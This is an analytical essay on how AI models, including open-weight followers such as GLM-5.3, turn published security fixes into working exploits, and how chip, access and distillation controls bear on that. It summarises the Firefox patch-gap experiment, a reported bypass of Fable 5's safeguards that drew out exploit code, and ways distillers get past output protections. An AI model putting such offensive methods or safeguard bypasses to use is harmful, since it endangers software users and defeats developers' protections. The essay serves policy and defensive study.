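*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published security fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The attacks relied on the patch gap, the time between Mozilla's publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox has 200 million users, so the experiment shows what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 against widely used software.

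GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could also have stolen the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. No company providing access to the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the experiments on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total. Much of that went into preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. A criminal would also have to do some of this preparation once, but could spread its cost over many attacks.

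The published fixes alone weren't enough for the attacks on the newest versions of Firefox, which all also used a separate, unpublished flaw to get around the browser's other defenses. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying.

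Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, could do similar work months earlier. Anthropic gave it 18 Firefox fixes, and it turned eight of them into exploits that ran the attacker's code. On Windows, where the source code isn't public, it built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the longest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours to write. The Epoch AI experiment shows that part of this ability is now available to anyone, but none of these tests harmed a real user.

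### The PHP emergency

A real emergency followed on October 21, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching around the world that resulted.

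Some attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, days before the fixes came out, and attempts surged soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on October 22 that none had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A few days later, attacks succeeded against decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract hackers. The feared wave of break-ins had still not come, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

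The main reason seems to be that the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that none of the publicly available exploits appeared to work. Two security companies, Calif and Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones but hadn't released them. Sanabria knew of no breaches, but warned that published exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have.

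Even so, the episode took Japanese banks offline and forced organizations everywhere to make urgent repairs. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

The PHP episode provides little direct evidence about followers, since closed models helped to find the flaws and nobody has shown that a follower helped to attack them. But the difficulty of exploiting a flaw is weak protection in a domain with a good verifier. Anyone can install an old version of PHP on a private computer and let a model try to break in any number of times. If follower models keep getting better at exploiting flaws, one that takes experts weeks today may not stay difficult for long.

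### How many flaws do attackers use?

More than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

If attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws from each year, the number exploited would have risen from fewer than 700 of those from 2025 to about 1,400 of those from 2026. However, AI may have found many minor flaws that no attacker would want, in which case the share should have fallen. The 1.4% figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers will exploit later.

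Exploits have become easier to write, but the share hasn't risen so far, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main thing holding attackers back. Attackers may not need many new exploits, because the old ones still work on unpatched computers and a stolen password is often easier to use. A count of flaws also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw in a popular product can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones.

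### Have open models led to serious attacks?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in early October 2026 that the warnings had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem alarming, anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

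Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after the PHP emergency, a serious GitLab flaw and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being "nervous about it". "Fine" may have been the wrong word for a period when the software industry must change how it works at great expense. But Lambert points out that an exploit is just one stage of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would also have to set up a website and get victims to visit it.

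The best reply is that few people would know if criminals were using a follower. Companies that run closed models can record what their users do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that fear of leaving such a record discouraged attackers from using closed models, and that GLM-5.2 freed them from that fear. A victim usually sees the effects of an attack and perhaps some of the code, which may look similar whichever model wrote it.

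Even the break-ins at the 14 companies came to light because the hacker was careless. The hacker launched attacks from a compromised server and edited a résumé on it, and investigators received a copy of the hacker's working files. A more careful criminal running an open-weight model at home would not leave such evidence.

If investigators can publicly link 5% of AI-assisted attacks to a particular model, 20 attacks with GLM-5.3 would have a 36% chance of producing no public case. The silence after a month or two is therefore weak evidence against dozens of moderate attacks. It is much better evidence against a disaster, because people would notice if hospitals or power grids failed across a country, even if they didn't know which model was responsible.

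Attackers have also used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to researchers at the security company Dream. Axios reported the finding on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The attack happened too early to involve that model's released weights, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the case doesn't show what followers have added to the danger.

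Lambert's evidence counts against the most dramatic predictions, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's claim that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". But it can't show that open-weight models have made little difference to ordinary crime, where their low cost and lack of supervision would probably matter first.

### Defenders have the same verifier

The check that rewards a follower for triggering a flaw also helps developers fix it. An input that reliably crashes a program proves that a flaw exists and shows developers where to look. After they change the code, they can rerun the input to see whether the program still crashes, and run its ordinary tests to see whether anything else has broken.

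Anthropic reports that in an earlier project on Firefox, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser while people were confirming and reporting the first flaw it had found. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, without confirming each case. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports.

Mozilla then used Mythos Preview on a larger scale. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and better methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

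Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out other advantages defenders have: they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can test software before releasing it. They also often get the best models earlier. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders given access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws before similarly capable models became widely available. AISI also sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to act. Firefox now ships updates weekly, so a four-month lag allows about 17 updates.

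Software maintainers still have to fix the flaws that AI finds, however. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Some maintainers may have made repairs that the list doesn't show, but the gap is too wide for unlisted repairs to explain all of it.

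A finished patch still has to reach users. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, according to Axios. Companies often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and installing it may mean shutting a system down. PHP also runs inside old routers and storage devices, whose owners may not know that the devices need an update.

Published fixes can even help attackers for a while, because each one points to a flaw that some users still have. For this reason, Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months. GLM-5.3's success suggests that the changed code can reveal enough to help attackers even without the report. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then releasing them faster.

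How much defenders gain also depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that current models can find, and its developers fix 90. An attacker who finds one of the 100 at random has a 10% chance that it still works, but an attacker who can find all 100 still has 10 to choose from. Partial repair protects well against a casual attacker but poorly against a persistent one until the developers find nearly every flaw.

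The balance may therefore differ between targets. A browser with expert developers and automatic updates could become much safer as AI improves, while a small company with neglected equipment becomes easier to attack. Ament and colleagues do not say which effect is larger overall, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves the question open.

### Biology has no quick patch

Developers can fix a program once and send the fix to millions of computers, but no one can update the human body this way. After Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, researchers designed vaccines within days or weeks, but the first large trials didn't report results until November. Factories then needed many more months to make enough doses for most of the world.

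Much of the delay came from checking whether a defense works. A computer can test a software repair in minutes, while a vaccine trial has to recruit thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. Slow experiments keep follower models from training themselves in biology, but they also delay defenders who want to use AI to develop treatments.

Some biological defenses don't require knowledge of the particular pathogen. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and better ventilation reduces the spread of many airborne diseases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the experts thought that mandatory screening combined with strong safeguards on AI models would reduce the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

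Those safeguards include keeping the most capable models closed, but that is no longer possible for a follower whose weights are already public. If such a model can give a trained biologist enough help to spread a known disease, the resulting epidemic will be just as hard to stop whether or not a biological verifier exists.

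## What does this mean for export controls?

Limits on chips can slow a follower's overall development, but they can't prevent it from practicing hacking, because that takes so little compute. Limits on model access are even less effective once a follower can practice. Controls on laboratory materials and services can prevent biological experiments, but they don't affect hacking.

### Three things a government can restrict

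| Restriction on | Effect on a follower in hacking | Effect on a follower in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fewer practice attempts, fewer training experiments, smaller models | Fewer predictions and designs, but just as many laboratory results |
| Access to stronger models | Fewer examples to copy, which practice can partly replace | Less advice to copy, and no quick way to replace it |
| Laboratory equipment, materials and services | None | Fewer experiments, and fewer chances for a user to carry out a plan |

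Much of the world's important software is free to download, so no government can keep a follower from getting programs to practice on. Biological experiments, however, need DNA, cells and instruments, which usually come from companies that could refuse to sell them.

### The price of practice

Self-training should make chips more important, because it replaces a teacher's answers with computation. A follower can copy an answer with one query, but if it trains itself, it has to use computation for every attempt, including the failures. It also needs many more attempts if it has no teacher to imitate first.

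The total cost can still be small. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. Of the money spent on Pro, 43.8% went on generating attempts, 12.7% on grading them and 43.5% on updating the model. Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 training steps. If that was the whole run, Pro made about 750,000 attempts at around $3.50 each.

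Only 4% of the tasks involved hacking. If those attempts cost as much as the others, Xiaomi paid about $104,000 for the hacking practice. Ten times as many attempts would have cost only about $1 million.

Pro could learn from the hacking tasks because it was already a good programmer, and 68% of its practice tasks were in coding. Someone starting with a model that is worse at programming might not be able to build a strong hacking model for $104,000.

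The $2.6 million also covers just one reinforcement learning run, and pretraining cost more. Xiaomi pretrained Pro on 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 7.6 × 10^24 operations here. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, pretraining took about 5 million chip-hours and cost about $10 million, roughly four times as much as the reinforcement learning. But a developer can reuse a pretrained model, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model. A developer that starts from someone else's open-weight model pays nothing for pretraining.

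Experiments are harder to avoid. Xiaomi trained Pro both with and without freezing the component that decides which parts of the network handle each token. Without the freeze, the workload became badly unbalanced over the first 20 steps. At the final run's average cost per step, 20 steps would have cost about $1.7 million. A developer still learning which methods work may pay for many such runs before the one it reports.

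Running the finished model for customers is a separate expense that grows with use. A company with millions of users may need far more chips for this than for reinforcement learning, but a developer that only publishes the weights can leave the expense to whoever runs the model.

A chip shortage therefore hurts a follower most when it wants to pretrain a larger model, try many ideas at once or serve many customers. It is a much smaller obstacle to making an existing model better at hacking.

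### Chip rules in 2026

The United States loosened one part of its chip controls in 2026 and tightened another. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS now considers each application separately.

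The US think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. But *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an average forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. A million H200s would be only about two and a half times that.

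Permission to sell chips to China doesn't guarantee that they will be delivered. China responded with a customs block and warnings against buying them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

China's own computing capacity remains limited. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Although this compares two sites rather than two countries, it suggests that China has a serious disadvantage in building the largest models. But Xiaomi needed only "thousands of GPUs" for its reinforcement learning.

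Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. INF Tech, for example, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia (Introl, *Remote Access Security Act*). BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop such arrangements. Sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It took effect on November 19 and gave data centers 90 days to get licenses for services they already provided.

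*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for such companies to "train advanced SI models" (SI means "super intelligence"). The rule also requires licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data center could rent about 760 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, Xiaomi's $2.6 million would buy 1.3 million chip-hours, which 760 chips could supply in about 71 days. The same chips could supply the hacking share in about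 three days, but would need more than nine months for pretraining. The threshold is therefore an obstacle to pretraining a large model, but not to practicing hacking with an existing one.

The rule also comes after many chips have reached Chinese users. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes data from the research firm SemiAnalysis indicating that China obtained more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train models in China and run them in foreign data centers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found several routes by which restricted chips probably reach China, including direct purchases by universities.

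It is hard to tell which chips particular followers used. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 names the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and which the United States stopped it from selling there in 2023. Z.ai's report on GLM-5 describes adapting the model to run on several makes of Chinese chip. But running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that Z.ai trained GLM-5 without American hardware.

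### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to models directly. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. On June 12, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

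The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the report revealed no special danger. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, foreign users could get everything in the report from a follower model despite the order.

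On June 26, the government let selected US organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software generally isn't one. The order also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied to foreigners from every country.

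Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defense based on distillation. If customers can reconstruct a model's abilities from its answers, the government could argue that giving them access amounts to giving them the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules treat finished software differently from its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the software.

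### What GLM-5.2's timing shows

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.ai set the launch for 5:21, the clock time at which Anthropic had received the order. In its announcement, Z.ai objected to powerful AI being a privilege that a few companies control and can withdraw at any moment.

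The timing shows that Z.ai saw the order as a chance to attract customers. People who lost access to Fable 5 also soon had a capable substitute that no government could switch off. However, the order can't have caused Z.ai to develop the model, because training takes far longer than a day. At most, it affected the release date and the marketing.

The timing also doesn't show that Z.ai had matched Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 and Fable 5 scored 1,587 on a test of preparing business documents. These are Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor beats another, and the 321-point gap means GLM-5.2 would win about 14% of comparisons. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Fable 5 on a test of training other models but was far behind at writing exploits.

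If GLM-5.3's later improvement came mainly from practice, the June order would have had little effect on it. Blocking access to a teacher matters more for skills that a follower can't test, such as explaining why an experiment failed. But the order was a response to a hacking report, and hacking is the domain where followers have the best substitute for a teacher.

### Controls on the experiment itself

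A biological experiment often begins with an order for synthetic DNA, which the supplier can screen. Screening works no matter which model advised the customer, even one whose weights are public.

US screening of DNA orders is mostly voluntary. Teran describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026. It would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. The bill relies on finding sequences that resemble known threats. AI design software may produce sequences that do the same harm without closely resembling them, so some experts want screening to predict what a sequence does. Such predictions would also be least reliable for unfamiliar designs.

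A national law would leave gaps, because a customer could order from a company in a country without one. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so screening has to cover the machines as well as the orders.

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 countries, already coordinates export controls on biological equipment such as large fermenters and certain DNA synthesizers. Basic incubators, pipettes and microscopes are too common in hospitals and schools to control effectively this way. Equipment controls are therefore better at limiting large or specialized projects than at stopping a small laboratory from doing routine work.

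Automated laboratories that sell experiments to customers deserve particular attention because they could supply both users who want a product and developers who want training data. The operator can see what each customer is testing, and a developer that needs thousands of results would be much easier to notice than a customer that orders a few. Checking customers and refusing dangerous experiments would limit both uses while letting ordinary research continue.

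Such rules would have less effect on a state or a large company with its own laboratories. Teran describes a science center in Shanghai that does molecular design, synthesis, and cell and animal studies in one place. American restrictions on laboratory services couldn't stop a Chinese developer from using results produced there.

### Buying time or encouraging independence?

The main argument for controls is that even a delay is useful. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. If chip controls added a month to that lead, software developers could fix more flaws before attackers had an equally capable open-weight model. A month would matter less in biology, unless governments used it to set up lasting protections such as DNA screening.

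Critics reply that controls encourage China to develop its own technology, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. A reader's comment published by ChinaTalk in 2025 made a version of this argument and suggested that the United States allow sales of chips for running models but restrict chips for training them. Reinforcement learning makes that distinction harder to maintain, because generating practice attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers. In Xiaomi's run, generating the attempts cost slightly more than updating the model.

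The evidence that chip controls are still speeding up China's chip industry is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that allowing H200 sales doesn't seem to have reduced China's efforts to replace American chips. If so, relaxing the controls gives followers more computing power now without making them more dependent on the United States later. The original controls may still have sped up that industry, since China may be unwilling to depend on American suppliers again after losing access once.

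Model access orders carry a similar risk with a smaller benefit. A business that has lost a model overnight has reason to prefer one it can run itself. If that brings followers more customers, they can spend more on training. Such orders can also take tools away from defenders. One security researcher told Axios that restricting the leading American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate what attackers will do as Chinese models improve.

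## What can protecting a model's outputs still prevent?

Protecting a model's outputs can stop a follower model from copying a skill, but the follower can still practice the skill on its own. In hacking, where a computer can check success, blocking a teacher model's answers probably delays a follower by a few months. The delay could be longer in biology, where nothing can quickly replace the teacher's advice and grades.

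### What a follower can take

A follower can take answers from its teacher, the reasoning behind them, records of agents at work, and grades on its own attempts.

A leading model's answers are the easiest of its outputs for a follower to replace, because if the follower sometimes solves a task, a verifier can identify its successes and training can make them more common. Distillation in its original technical form also trained the student on the probability the teacher gave every possible next word. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies don't give customers these probabilities, so a follower can copy only the text.

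A teacher's reasoning steps help a follower most on problems it can't yet solve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, calls reasoning steps a prime target in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A follower practicing against a verifier can develop its own reasoning, because training strengthens the steps that tend to lead to success, but it may need a great many attempts to find a step that a teacher could have shown it once.

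An agent's record lists each action it took and what happened as a result. These records are harder to replace than single answers, because a verifier can confirm that an agent finished a task but not which of its hundreds of actions helped, and an untrained student may never finish. MiniMax mainly sought these records in its 13 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The imitation data for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, came to 20 billion tokens.

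Grades do the same job as a verifier, so a follower needs them least where it has one.

### The teacher as grader

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. A follower trained this way doesn't copy the teacher's text, and if the teacher judges answers better than it writes them, the follower can learn to give better answers than the teacher usually does.

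Running an exploit's code is a cheaper and more reliable way to check it than asking a teacher model. For a laboratory plan, a strong model's opinion may be the best quick signal available. Suppose a grader approves 70% of workable plans and 40% of unworkable ones. If its mistakes are random, the follower still gets 30% of the learning signal that a perfect grader would provide. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the follower may learn to write plans that the grader approves but that fail in the laboratory.

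DeepSeek probably didn't gain much this way. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges for all purposes. Even if every one had been a grade, they would have covered only about six training steps of the size Xiaomi used. Lambert expected a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

However, a follower could use a modest number of grades to train its own grader, which it could then use as often as it liked. Explanations would make those grades more useful. Frontier Model Forum describes developers asking a model for its full grading method, including how it identifies errors and weighs them. Many honest researchers also use models as graders, so a company can't simply refuse all such requests. But it can refuse to grade dangerous biology plans, and the follower would then have to rely on a weaker model's grades.

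### Withholding answers

Blocking a topic removes the examples a follower model would need to copy. Anthropic's filters stop Claude Fable 5 from answering many hacking questions. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which these filters reportedly stopped a rival developer from using Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking.

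That account comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, involving illicit distillation, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. This is encouraging, but the report includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish.

Blocking works best for a narrow subject that few customers need. Javaheri and colleagues consider it a sensible trade-off for hacking but not for general skills. Removing steps from mathematical proofs, for example, would hurt mathematicians as much as distillers.

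A company can also send flagged requests to a weaker model. Fable 5's go to Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer. A distiller may get one too, but only from Opus 4.8, which scores about half as high as Fable 5 on ExploitBench. Those answers could still teach a weaker follower something, but they would be much less useful for training GLM-5.3, which already scores higher than Opus 4.8.

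Restricting a model to vetted users goes further, since everyone else gets no answers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Such a restriction also shuts out most honest customers, as the June access order did on a larger scale. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling general access to its models, so vetting will probably cover only the most dangerous ones.

### Hiding or altering the reasoning

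OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Researchers have also tried changing the text so that student models learn less from it. In antidistillation sampling, the teacher model favors words that should make a student worse, which also lowers the teacher's own accuracy. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that the student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%.

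In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping the answer correct. This hurt students more, and it hurt the strongest students most. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that another kind of rewriting weakened students with up to 32 billion parameters.

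Those experiments measured students right after imitation. Javaheri and colleagues also measured them after reinforcement learning, and most of the protection disappeared.

| Protection | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Student after imitation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling (Libon and colleagues) | 20% | About 40% less accurate | Not measured |
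| Rewritten reasoning (Ma and colleagues) | None | Up to 61.3% less accurate | Not measured |
| Antidistillation sampling, low or mild (Javaheri and colleagues) | 10% or 30% | Less accurate | Almost no difference |
| Antidistillation sampling, high (Javaheri and colleagues) | 86% | Less accurate | Still less accurate |
| Summarized reasoning (Javaheri and colleagues) | None | Less accurate | Almost no difference |

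The only alteration with a lasting effect also ruined the teacher. A company would probably not accept even a 10% loss in a product. After reinforcement learning, the students taught on mildly altered text also did better than a student that had never had a teacher.

The cold-start calculation helps explain this. If a protection cuts a student's initial success rate from 5% to 2%, the student needs groups of 41 attempts instead of 16 to have the same chance of at least one success. The early part of training then takes about two and a half times as many attempts, but the student can still learn.

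Javaheri and colleagues used students with at most 3 billion parameters and tested them only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large model learning to hack. The result also depends on a verifier, since the students recovered by practicing on problems with known answers. A student that learned biology from altered reasoning might keep its errors, because it would have no quick way to discover them. The weakest protections in these experiments could therefore work better in subjects where students can't check their own answers.

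### Detecting bulk queries

A single request from a distiller can look ordinary, so Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts that target one narrow skill. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

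Detection has to work quickly to prevent copying. Javaheri and colleagues think current systems mostly recognize copying campaigns afterward, and they want researchers to develop systems that intervene in real time. Detection will probably also work better against someone collecting millions of agent records than against someone who needs only 1,000 good answers. None of these sources measures how much worse a student model turns out when a company interrupts queries from the student's developer.

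On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It recommends that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the responses they give to suspected distillers.

Altering responses only for suspected distillers spares most customers, but mistakes could be common. Suppose 1% of heavy users are distillers, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 1% of honest heavy users. Slightly more than half of the flagged users would be honest, and they would get worse answers without knowing why. A company might prefer to ask flagged users for identification before altering their responses.

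### US accusations and the replies

The advisory followed months of accusations. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the US president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about foreign distillation of American models. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that Kratsios blamed entities based mainly in China and promised to help American companies identify distillation campaigns. But he also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026).

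In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. ThePrint reports that Anthropic made similar claims that month about seven Chinese developers and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. The seven included Xiaomi, so the large Xiaomi models used to train the company's 9-billion-parameter student model may themselves have been trained on Claude's outputs.

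Some details in the advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in August 2025 or later. These errors are a reason for caution about claims that outsiders can't check, though they don't refute the general accusation.

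Chinese officials answered the complaint at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique. The official said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers and patents. The government documents among them encouraged distillation but didn't tell companies to use American models.

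The harder dispute is over how much distillation contributed to the Chinese developers' models. The advisory calls it "core", but two people familiar with the developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Lambert thinks the data that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could have meaningfully improved their models, but doesn't consider it crucial. Reinforcement learning requires the student model's own attempts, which a teacher can't supply.

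Results from Xiaomi's small student suggest that how much protecting a model's outputs can prevent depends on the skill. Distillation accounted for 81% of the student's total gain on SWE-bench Pro, 62% on Xiaomi's hacking test and 18% on SWE-bench Verified. These shares are somewhat artificial, because the later practice built on what the student had already copied. The accusers have published counts of queries and tokens, but these are not enough to work out how good the same follower would have been without those queries.

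### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about equally good at general software work, but GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits. Kimi K3 could then approach the leading models in general ability while lacking one of their most dangerous skills. The government testers saw that skill in the closed models because they had turned off the external safeguards, which a distiller can't do.

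The US accusations fit this explanation. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked fast, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only a few days in June and then again from July 1, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot may also have been the rival that reportedly tried and failed to learn hacking from Fable 5, since Anthropic's report has only one distillation case involving that model. That would considerably strengthen the explanation.

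Results from two GLM models suggest that practice can close such a gap. GLM-5.2 was even worse than Kimi K3 at exploits, but after further training that included hacking practice, GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3.

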